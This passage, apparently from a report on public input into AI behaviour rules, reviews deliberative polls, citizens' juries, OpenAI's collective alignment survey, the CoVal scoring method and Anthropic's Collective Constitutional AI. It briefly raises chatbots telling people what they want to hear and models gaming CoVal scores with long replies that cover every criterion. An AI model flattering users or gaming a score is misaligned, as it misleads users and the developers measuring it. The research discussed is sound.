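Deliberation also reduced the share of people who answered "don't know". Averaged over the 26 proposals, it fell from 10.8% to 6.5% in the United States, from 10.0% to 4.6% in Germany, from 7.3% to 4.3% in Spain and from 6.7% to 4.7% in Brazil. The share started much higher on the least familiar questions. When asked whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role, 23.5% of Americans answered "don't know" before deliberation and 12.9% did afterwards.

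Because the polls included a "don't know" option, their results help distinguish undecided people forming an opinion from others changing their minds. The share of Germans who wanted information chatbots to be consistent and predictable grew from 63.2% to 75.0% over the weekend, while "don't know" fell from 14.1% to 2.7% and opposition stayed at about 10%. The increase seems to have come mostly from undecided people forming an opinion, with few opponents changing their minds. By contrast, American opposition to the secret use of past conversations rose by 16.1 points while "don't know" fell by only 6.5, so much of the change must have come from people who had been in favour.

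Part of the fall in "don't know" answers might have happened anyway, because people were answering the questions a second time. The control tables can't be used to check this because they contain only average ratings.

Participants also learned less than the phrase "considered judgement" might suggest. When asked what it means for a chatbot to have hallucinations (confident false statements), 34.0% of American participants chose the right answer before the forum and 49.6% did afterwards. In Brazil the share rose from 25.3% to 32.7%. At the end, only 24.4% of American participants could say what kind of data language models learn from. Chang and colleagues found that, on questions with a single right answer, gains in knowledge came with fewer "don't know" responses. They take this as a sign that people were filling gaps in their knowledge more than giving up false beliefs.

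Some of the learning may have come from outside the discussions. The share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys. A person who first tried a chatbot in that period and then opposed secret memory may have been reacting to the product as much as to what other participants said.

### Agreement on principles, division on details

After deliberation, opinion in all four countries favoured letting chatbots do many things as long as people know about it. Between 64% and 79% opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user, but between 52% and 63% supported it if the user is informed. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, calls this openness to well-informed use a recurring theme of Meta's forums. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that runs them.

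A specification also has to settle how a chatbot informs people, and participants did not agree on this. When the forum asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot, the most popular American answer at first was every time it replies (33.6%). After deliberation only 19% wanted that, and most of the rest were split almost evenly between being told once, on registering (39%), and getting occasional reminders (37%). Spanish support for a notice with every reply fell from 21.6% to 6%. So on this question, too, a developer who polled Americans before deliberation would have picked a different rule from one who polled them afterward.

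The countries divided further over whether chatbots should be humanlike at all. In both Spain and Germany, about four in ten people began on each side. After discussing the same proposals in separate national forums, the two countries moved in opposite directions, with Spain ending at 53.7% in favour and Germany at 45.4% against. A company with one model and one specification can't satisfy everyone with either answer. It could set different defaults by country, or use the rule that all four countries accepted, which is to permit a humanlike style when the user has been told.

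Answers about romance were harder to reconcile. At the end of the forum, 78.2% of Brazilian participants wanted developers to train chatbots to keep to friendly companionship and avoid romantic relationships. But 63.7% agreed that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they want within the law. Because these figures total 141.9%, at least 41.9% of the participants must have supported both positions. The minimum overlap before deliberation was 38%, so the tension remained after the weekend.

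The two views can be reconciled if participants meant that users may flirt as much as they like but the developer should train the chatbot to turn them down. Nobody asked participants whether they meant this, and a questionnaire that takes proposals one at a time doesn't require them to reconcile their answers. A citizens' jury has to reconcile its recommendations because they form a single text that readers will check for contradictions.

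Other pairs of answers were compatible. Between 66% and 73% wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, and between 69% and 75% wanted users to be able to control how predictable chatbots are. A default that users can change would satisfy both preferences, and most rules in OpenAI's Model Spec work this way.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

If people's opinions move in a predictable direction once they start thinking about a question, a developer might find that direction more cheaply. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested a similar idea. They recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each a set of proposals from earlier deliberative polls. The proposals included 34 from the American part of the Meta forum. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. The rest chatted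 with a bot about travel.

On the Meta proposals, average ratings tended to shift in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as after deliberation. The people who had talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such tendency, so chatbot use alone was not the cause. This suggests that some of deliberation's effect comes from exposure to facts and arguments, which a chatbot can also supply.

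But deliberation had brought participants' ratings closer together, while ratings spread slightly further apart after the chatbot conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, whereas other participants in a deliberation disagree with them, but their analysis doesn't confirm this.

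A developer could sensibly use such conversations to find questions on which people are likely to change their minds, then take those questions to a real deliberative poll. Replacing the poll with these conversations would be harder to defend, because the chatbot would be arguing about the rules for its own conduct and its developer would be collecting the answers. The average opinion may also move in the right direction while people's views grow further apart.

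Hewitt and colleagues also warn that results on fast-changing subjects such as AI can go out of date quickly. The 2023 participants judged chatbots that mostly answered questions, and within a year Meta was asking about software that acts on people's behalf.

### From chatbots to agents

Meta's third forum, in October 2024, involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of about 1,000. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, summarises the results on 19 proposals about AI agents. Participants preferred to make active choices about whether an agent remembers their behaviour and preferences, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They were also less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making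 their actions clear.

On memory, the new participants reached a similar conclusion to those in 2023, who wanted to know about the use of their past conversations and to be able to delete them. This doesn't replicate the earlier result, because the countries, products and questions were all different.

The November 2025 poll on agents, in the United States and India, was Stanford's first forum for several companies at once. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

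Participants also wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking people about their norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred this to an agent inferring norms from someone's location or language. This preference is specific enough to write directly into a specification. For example, an agent drafting a message to a user's boss would ask how formal to be rather than guess from the fact that the user lives in Delhi.

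The finding on approval is clear enough for moving someone's savings or reordering their washing powder, but it could support either answer for a repeat prescription, which is both medical and routine. If an agent asks about everything, people also learn to press "approve" without reading. A developer would need to know where participants draw the line, such as the sum of money above which they want to be asked, and how they feel about approving a whole series of purchases at once. The summaries from Stanford and Meta report only general directions of opinion, without percentages or a comparison with controls.

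Stanford has announced a larger industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

### What the companies did with the answers

According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the 2025 forum would cover decisions about policy and product development. Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's mentions a rule or product that any of the six companies changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards, but support for existing priorities is not evidence that the public influenced the company. The Behavioural Insights Team, which designed and delivered the 2024 forum, says its work with Meta has produced concrete recommendations, but this does not show that a company adopted them.

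Outsiders cannot easily see this kind of influence. A company might have dropped a plan for silent memory after reading the American figures without the public knowing. Companies could show how the results affected their decisions by publishing each proposal with its result, their decision and their reasons, including where they went against the participants. Microsoft took part in the 2025 forum and released its draft code of conduct ten months later, so it had an obvious opportunity to do this.

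Although Siu has more reason than most to speak well of these forums, she argued in September 2025 that voluntary experiments "aren't enough". Meta had sponsored three forums by then, but after press reports about the company's internal AI guidelines, she wrote that small groups behind closed doors still frequently decide how AI behaves. She asked policymakers to create incentives for companies to deliberate with the public.

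### Deliberating about a law

Public deliberation about AI can also concern the law rather than a behaviour specification. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The poll sampled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With only 52 people, percentages for Colorado have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the national results are more informative.

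The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing, but not generative AI such as chatbots. Participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that build these systems and the organisations that use them. A typical question about such a law might be whether a landlord must tell a rejected tenant that software scored the application, a duty that a court could enforce. A behaviour specification would instead guide a developer in training a chatbot, for example on what to say when the tenant asks for help with an appeal.

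Briefing materials for a question about a law have to explain who would be liable and what compliance would cost, while those for a question about a chatbot's behaviour have to show realistic conversations. Strong support for a proposal of one kind also doesn't imply support for one of the other kind. Someone may want a legal right to an explanation from the landlord and still have no view on how frank a chatbot should be about the tenant's chances.

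## Citizens' juries on decisions made by AI

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered how much accuracy it is worth giving up to be able to explain an AI system's decision to the person it affects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, had to write guidance on explaining such decisions, and it commissioned the juries together with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester.

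### Two juries and four decisions

A jury of 18 people met in Coventry for five days, and another jury of 18 met in Manchester the following week. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). Both juries had the same two facilitators and heard the same presentations. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) names the five expert witnesses. Sonia Olhede explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. Allan Tucker described the kinds of explanation a system might give.

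On the third and fourth days the jurors discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they worked through the advantages and drawbacks of three imaginary systems in small groups, then voted privately for one. The table shows the combined votes of both juries.

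| Decision | A (right 75% of the time, explains itself fully) | B (right 85% of the time, explains itself in part) | C (right 95% of the time, gives no reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Choosing A over C means accepting 20 more mistakes in every hundred decisions. Only one juror would accept this in the kidney case and none in the stroke case, but 15 of the 36 would in the offender case. At the end of the week, no juror thought AI should explain its decisions in every setting, and only one wanted AI to give explanations where a human normally would not.

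### What the reasons add to the votes

Jurors said that a stroke patient needs fast treatment, seldom asks how the doctors reached the diagnosis, and can hear the details later. In recruitment, they cared more about giving rejected applicants useful feedback than about accuracy. They doubted that any job has a single best candidate. The discussion of offenders was the most heated. Jurors wanted explanations that would show an offender what to change and help people spot bias, and some doubted that software could judge anyone's potential to reoffend.

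These reasons also apply to cases the jurors weren't asked about. If an explanation is worth having when someone can use it to challenge a decision or do better next time, then someone whose loan application is refused by a bank should get one too, since they could correct an error or pay off a debt.

Reasons also let other people check the thinking behind a vote. A Coventry group said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That is true of the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who is passed over might badly want to know why. The ICO concedes that its questions may have led jurors to think more about the majority who receive a correct decision than about the minority who don't.

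On kidney matching, 13 jurors said it was very or fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation, yet only three voted for a system that would provide one. At least ten jurors therefore valued explanations but would give them up for accuracy. A developer who asked only how important explanations are would have missed this. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred AI that can explain itself, but nobody asked them what they would give up for it.

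A survey can ask about that trade-off without any discussion. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which people answered questions that checked they understood both terms, then used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation for several uses of AI. They also put accuracy first, so a well-designed questionnaire might have been enough for this part of the British finding.

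The juries influenced the ICO. After they met, it refined its outline of the guidance, which had three principles, including that explanations should suit the context. Van der Veer and colleagues confirm that the findings informed the version the ICO later produced with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The guidance could not drop explanations in medicine, however the jurors voted, because data protection law already gave people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions. The ICO also noted that nobody had asked the jurors what an explanation should contain or when people should receive it, and organisations wanted guidance on both.

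### Juries that write their own recommendations

The British ballot offered three systems, whereas an Australian jury wrote its own recommendations. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 adults considered under which circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. In March and April 2023, the jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, then three days together in Sydney. They watched videos by four experts, questioned the experts, and drafted recommendations, each of which needed 24 votes to pass.

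Fifteen recommendations passed, and several went well beyond the question. The jurors wanted a national charter for AI in health care, run by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors. They wanted governments to consider free and open-source software, so that the public could inspect and own it. They also set conditions, such as training staff before a system goes into use and letting patients refuse it. One juror opposed requiring training data that represents the whole population because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better, an exception that a score of 2 out of 7 would not have revealed.

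EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss panel, run by a technical university in Lausanne, in which 40 people deliberated for four days in November 2025. In a survey beforehand, 90% of 734 respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. In its 20 proposals, the panel also asked for labels on work made by humans, which the organisers had not asked about.

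Thirteen of the 15 Australian recommendations passed unanimously. Some were so broad that few people would vote against them, such as a guideline on patients' rights that respects individual values. A high voting threshold also gives jurors a reason to soften anything controversial until nobody objects.

Saintraint's *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes an Irish jury of 24 members that met between September and December 2024. Members voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three. This rule lets a jury adopt a sharper proposal that some members merely tolerate, though in principle a proposal that nobody likes could also pass. All 25 final recommendations were for national policy, including a statutory regulator for AI in health care and a national strategy by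 2026. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) also mentions a minority report.

No sponsor was bound to act on either jury's recommendations. According to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, the radiologists' college promised to consider the Australian recommendations and reply publicly. A year after the jury met, Carter and colleagues reported no decision resulting from it. The Irish jurors sent an open letter to two ministers in February 2025, and the government had not responded by the end of that month. The ICO's juries probably had more effect because the ICO already had a document to write and a deadline for it.

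### Turning a recommendation into a rule

The tenth Australian recommendation is among the most precise. To win approval, an AI system must "perform equal to or better than current standard health care practice". The jurors addressed this to a regulator, but a developer could turn it into an instruction for a chatbot:

> When a user asks for a diagnosis, give one only if tests in the past year have shown that you perform at least as well as standard care for that condition. Otherwise, explain what the symptoms might mean and say what kind of clinician the user should see.

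The developer added the second sentence and the year. The jurors asked only for tests "at regular intervals". The rule does not define standard care, which could mean a specialist in Sydney or whatever care a user in a remote town can get, and that may be a nurse on the telephone.

"Equal to or better" is harder still. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors find 40 of them and wrongly alarm 95 healthy people. The chatbot finds 46 but wrongly alarms 190. It makes more mistakes in total than the doctors (194 against 105) but misses fewer sick people (four against ten). Whether the chatbot performs better depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to alarm a healthy person.

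The jurors' reasons help a little, since they wrote that the recommendation would ensure "accuracy and specificity". In medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people a test correctly clears. It is 90% for these doctors and 80% for the chatbot, so on that reading the chatbot fails. But the jurors drafted their text over a weekend and may have meant the word loosely. A developer could invite them back for an hour, show them the two sets of figures and ask. It could also ask about a chatbot that beats doctors on average but does worse for Aboriginal patients. The jurors' concern for fairness suggests they would reject it, though their tenth recommendation doesn't mention the problem.

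### Selection by lottery

Organisers invite people at random and then draw the jury from those who accept, as Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) explain in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Quotas set the minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. A panel of 100 in Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, as well as 30 to 36 people with a college degree. An algorithm makes a random draw that satisfies every quota.

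Quotas can correct only for characteristics that organisers record. In Australia, invitations to 6,000 households produced 109 eligible volunteers, or 1.8%. In Switzerland, 44% of those who answered the survey had been through higher education, compared with 49% of those willing to give up four days. The draw more than corrected for this difference, as 37.5% of the final panel had been through higher education. But no quota limited how many participants enjoyed discussing AI, and Carter and colleagues accept that their jurors may have been more civic-minded than other Australians.

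The British organisers recruited through adverts, mostly on a job website, so their 451 applicants were not a random sample. But they asked applicants how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions, and chose jurors whose answers roughly matched a national survey. This guards against a jury of enthusiasts, which the weighting in Meta's chatbot forum could not do.

Dropouts can leave a jury short of the demographic quotas it was selected to meet. Assos and colleagues examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out most often. If a jury of 18 has three members under 25, and each has a 20% chance of not turning up, the jury has a 49% chance of losing at least one of them. Organisers therefore keep reserves, but must choose them before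 knowing who will be missing. Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then select the reserves who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, this kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did, with fewer reserves.

### Whether two juries agree

The Coventry and Manchester juries followed the same programme, so comparing them shows how much a verdict depends on which 18 people serve. They voted similarly on the stroke, kidney and offender scenarios. On job shortlisting, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system.

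If 36 people made up their minds separately and were then split at random into two groups of 18, a gap this wide in support for B would appear about 2% of the time. With four decisions to compare, chance could still explain it. Jurors also influence each other, since one good argument can sway a whole room and discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leaned. The votes of 18 jurors after five days together therefore carry less information about the public than the votes of 18 people who decided separately.

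The figures are rough, even on the generous assumption that the jurors were a random sample and voted independently. The 33 votes for C on kidney matching would then suggest that between 78% and 97% of the public would agree after the same five days, a clear majority. The 15 votes for A and 13 for B on offenders don't show which system more people would prefer.

The two juries agreed on the other three decisions, which suggests that those results didn't depend much on who the jurors were. But both juries had the same briefing, so if the scenarios were slanted, both could have reached the same slanted answer.

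### Witnesses, organisers and the question

Van der Veer and colleagues point to one such slant. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker for people who have had strokes. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. No rejected applicant or offender spoke. The kidney patient may have made accuracy seem more urgent, which would exaggerate the difference between medicine and the other settings. Hearing from a rejected applicant might have strengthened the case for explanations, in which case the votes understate the difference. The study can't show which effect was greater.

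The British organisers had three outsiders check all the materials for bias, and the researchers who analysed the jurors' reasons had no part in running the juries. The Australian team was less separate from its jury. All four experts and the facilitators were co-authors of the paper, and the researchers sorted the jurors' questions into draft categories before the jury settled the final list. The experts did review one another's videos.

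A direct test would be to give two juries the same question but different witnesses and facilitators. At the British rates, paying a second jury of 18 would cost £9,450, and the venue, staff and recruitment would add a good deal more.

The question may also have been too narrow, which different witnesses would not fix. The British juries had to decide whether AI should provide explanations "even if that results in less accurate decisions". The ICO acknowledges that some experts call this a false choice, because there are ways to explain very accurate systems. Van der Veer and colleagues add that a simple system is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, and that developers could show users the results of both.

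Researchers in Brussels assumed even more in the question they put to a jury. They asked about 20 residents for guiding principles and red lines for an AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. The residents produced a list of households to put first, along with values and conditions for enforcing them. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped to run the jury, conclude that it gave ordinary people a real voice but narrowed the problem they could discuss, and risked producing the same generic principles that experts write. A company that asks a jury when its chatbot should alert a teenager's parents has likewise already decided that it sometimes should. Adding "if ever" to the question, as the Australians did with "if any", would let the jury answer that it never should.

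## Turning scenario ratings into rules for a model

A citizens' jury produces written recommendations that a developer's staff can copy into a specification or argue with, whereas after a scenario survey someone has to work out which rule would fit the numbers. OpenAI used people's rankings of chatbot replies to change a clause in its Model Spec, and published an account of the process in August 2025.

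### From rankings to a changed clause

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They judged invented conversations on subjects where the best answer might depend on a person's values, and did not read the Model Spec itself. Each conversation came with four possible replies, three generated to represent different opinions about how to answer and one written by GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies to 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices.

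This took far longer than an ordinary scenario survey. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, participants first flagged any reply they found unacceptable. They then ranked all four replies twice, first by their own preference and then by what would be best for the world. The median time was 22 minutes per prompt, and OpenAI paid $60 for an opening survey and the first five prompts. Participants therefore had time to think, but they worked alone, without a briefing or anyone to challenge their views.

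OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec by giving the Spec to a reasoning model and having it rank the same replies. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

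OpenAI then tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the rankings and the reasons, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to people's. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but no researcher can read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

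The proposals went to internal review. One adopted change concerns political persuasion, and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the old and new wording. The old clause allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. "General" could describe the topic or the audience. The new clause keeps the condition about manipulation but makes clear that the audience must be broad, so a chatbot may write a speech for a named candidate if it is meant for the general public.

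OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants favoured letting the chatbot tailor political content more closely to its readers, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but put it off until it had done more work on safeguards.

The decision on tailored political content is easy to defend, because the survey couldn't measure the danger. A single letter written for one undecided voter looks harmless to a participant, and the harm appears only when a campaign orders ten million of them. OpenAI accepts that people judged replies in isolation, without weighing principles against each other, such as allowing erotica against keeping children safe. It concludes that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice.

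However, this also means the company decided which results to follow after seeing them. The change to the political clause clarified an existing rule but did not reverse it. The study is therefore better evidence that a survey can reveal unclear wording than that it can overturn one of its sponsor's principles.

OpenAI also did not show participants the final wording. It concedes that deciding whether comments on particular conversations support a general rule "is not an exact science", and that the only real check would be to ask people about the change and its effects. Asking them would have been feasible, since 685 of the participants later returned for another study.

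### What 80% agreement can hide

An average of 80% could mean that the model sides with an 80% majority on every pair of replies, in which case no rewording of the Spec could raise the figure. It could also mean that the model agrees with everybody on four pairs out of five and with nobody on the fifth, in which case one clause conflicts badly with what people want. OpenAI broke the results down by section of the Spec, which helps to distinguish these cases, but a section can contain both easy and hard comparisons.

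In one of the published prompts, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Reply A lists environmental, medical, ethical and cultural considerations and calls the decision a personal one. Reply B calls eating beef a personal right and says it would be undesirable for governments or groups to impose diets. Reply C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and reply D tells people to stop because cows are sentient.

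Of the 14 people who ranked these replies, 13 preferred A to D. Seven preferred A to B, six preferred B, and one called it a tie. Leaving out the tie, a model that always put A first would have matched people's choices in 20 of 27 comparisons, or 74%. Most of those matches come from ranking A above D, which takes an extreme position. The near-even split between A and B is more useful to someone writing a specification, because it raises a question about the rule itself. If a chatbot should leave a choice to the user, may it also argue that such choices ought to be left to individuals?

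People's personal rankings can also conflict with their rankings for the world. One of the fourteen put C first for themselves and last for the world, and called D unacceptable but ranked it second best for the world. This may have been deliberate, or they may have mixed up the letters. A developer who trained a model on this person's personal ranking would get different guidance from one who used their ranking for the world. OpenAI compared its model with the personal rankings.

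Participants disagreed about what sort of question they were answering. OpenAI had chosen prompts where values might matter. In 47% of the 18,384 assessments on Hugging Face, people said the answer depended on a person's values or culture, but in 29% they said the question had a single correct answer. Someone who thinks a question has one right answer may well see a balanced reply as evasive.

The 80% may also not be due to the Spec alone. OpenAI notes that its model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have favoured replies that people tend to like whether or not the Spec required them. A different model might also read the same clauses differently. A researcher could test how much the text contributes by having the model rank the replies again without the Spec, or with a key clause reversed, and measuring how far agreement falls.

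### Scoring a reply by people's criteria

A ranking shows which reply someone preferred but not why, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same survey. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that a reply might meet and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the chatbot should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

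The total is large, but only about 17 people on average contributed to each prompt. That is the size of a citizens' jury and is too few for reliable percentages.

Hitzig and colleagues combine the ratings into a score for any reply. Each criterion that the reply meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and they divide the sum by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly. Sixteen people count for twice as much as one person, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

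Here is an invented example for the girl who fainted.

| Criterion | Average rating | People | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges her to see a doctor | +8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Helps her choose an adult to tell | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Promises to keep it from her parents | 0 | 16 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Gives the number of a helpline | +10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The highest possible score is 38. A reply that urges her to see a doctor and helps her choose an adult gets 28, or 74%. It still gets 74% if it also promises to keep everything from her parents.

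Suppose, though, that eight of the sixteen people rated the promise +9 and the other eight rated it −9. The average would be zero, the same as if everyone had been indifferent. A developer who looked only at scores would conclude that the promise doesn't matter, even though it is the only thing in the table that people would argue about. The helpline contributes nearly as much as the adult because the one person who thought of it gave it a 10. This happens in the real data too, since participants did not see each other's written criteria and only the person who wrote a criterion rated it.

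#### Where the conflicts go

The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that contradict each other. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection but also to use a neutral tone, without scolding or applauding him.

Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version, CoVal-core, by merging similar criteria and choosing up to four highly rated ones per prompt that did not conflict. Under the four criteria for the manager's prompt, the chatbot should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage advertising for men only. The moral objection and the neutral tone are both left out. The shorter list is easier to train a model on, but it leaves open whether the chatbot should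 tell the manager that he is doing something wrong, the question on which a specification would have been most useful.

Some core criteria still conflict. In one scenario, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion is to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as others. The version of GPT-5 used for chat got full marks on both, although its sample wording left a blank for whatever the family believed. Someone with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to accept that affirming the relationships was neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects their participants' dominant views.

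They also warn against training models to maximize the score. A model could earn a high score by writing long replies that cover every criterion, and some criteria reflect the crowd's biases. They present CoVal as a diagnostic tool that lets anyone remove a criterion they dislike and see whether the ranking of models changes.

#### What the validation tested

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. For each of 140 prompts, they took the reply that the crowd had originally ranked highest and had a language model revise it in two ways. In one version, the model added things the criteria called for. In the other, it improved helpfulness and clarity without seeing the criteria. Participants then ranked all three replies.

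When two replies had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs, or roughly 2.3 of the three pairs for each prompt.

These figures are compatible because a group's ranking is easier to predict than one person's. If 62% of people prefer the first of two replies, a score that favours it will correctly predict the group's ranking even though it is wrong about 38% of the members. The scores are therefore more useful for setting a single default than for guessing what a particular user wants.

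The test was also fairly hard, since all three replies were derived from the same popular original. The scores were most reliable when they were far apart and close to guesswork when they were similar, so they will be little help to a developer choosing between two nearly equal replies. In retests, people's own answers were also least consistent on such choices.

The full scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs of the original replies, and the core scores on 58%. The same people had ranked these replies and rated the criteria in one sitting. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the later 75%, because the sets of replies were so different. But 61% is not much better than guessing. Perhaps the list of criteria left out much of what people cared about, or the scoring rule combined the criteria badly. People may also use different standards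 when they rank than when they rate, as Slovic's gamblers did when they chose between bets and then priced them.

Although 685 people returned and saw only prompts they had judged before, their answers can't show whether their opinions stayed the same. Two of the three replies were new, and participants had originally ranked the third against three replies that did not appear again. No pair of replies appeared in both studies, so nobody could contradict an earlier choice. If a man preferred blunt answers in the first study and gentle ones in the second, the data could not show that his opinion had changed, because he might simply have liked the new gentle reply better. A retest would need the same replies, or the same criteria to rate again. Adding one old pair to each prompt would have provided this with little extra work.

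### Voting on the principles themselves

In 2023, Anthropic had asked people to vote on principles directly, so that nobody would have to infer them from cases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which Anthropic ran with an organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project. The organisers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region, leaving out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI.

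Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and proposals they thought no constitution could bring about. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no means of doing so. They would presumably have removed a rule about alerting a teenager's parents for the same reason, though OpenAI now sends such alerts in rare cases. The average participant cast 34 votes, about one for every eight remaining statements.

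Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other, and kept the statement if the product was above about 0.72. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% of each to agree.

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. Suppose two-thirds of voters belong to the larger group and 90% of them agree with a statement, but only 45% of the smaller group do. Overall, 75% of people agree, but the product is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, so the statement fails. An ordinary majority was far from enough to get a principle adopted, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. The paper is right that some people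 would still have to live with principles they voted against.

Like the Australian jury's voting threshold, this high bar favours statements too broad to settle anything. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 resulting principles, which include preferring the response that is "as smart as possible", the one that is "most worthwhile", and the one that has "the most good qualities". The researchers had started the vote with some more divisive examples, including that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and that it should protect free speech even when faced with offensive content, but neither of these is among the 75.

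The principles that do have content can conflict. One favours the response that least invades privacy, another the response least likely to let a human come to harm "through inaction", and a third the response that most respects human autonomy. All three apply to the girl who fainted, but they don't settle whether her parents should know. Huang and colleagues say they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

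#### The trained model

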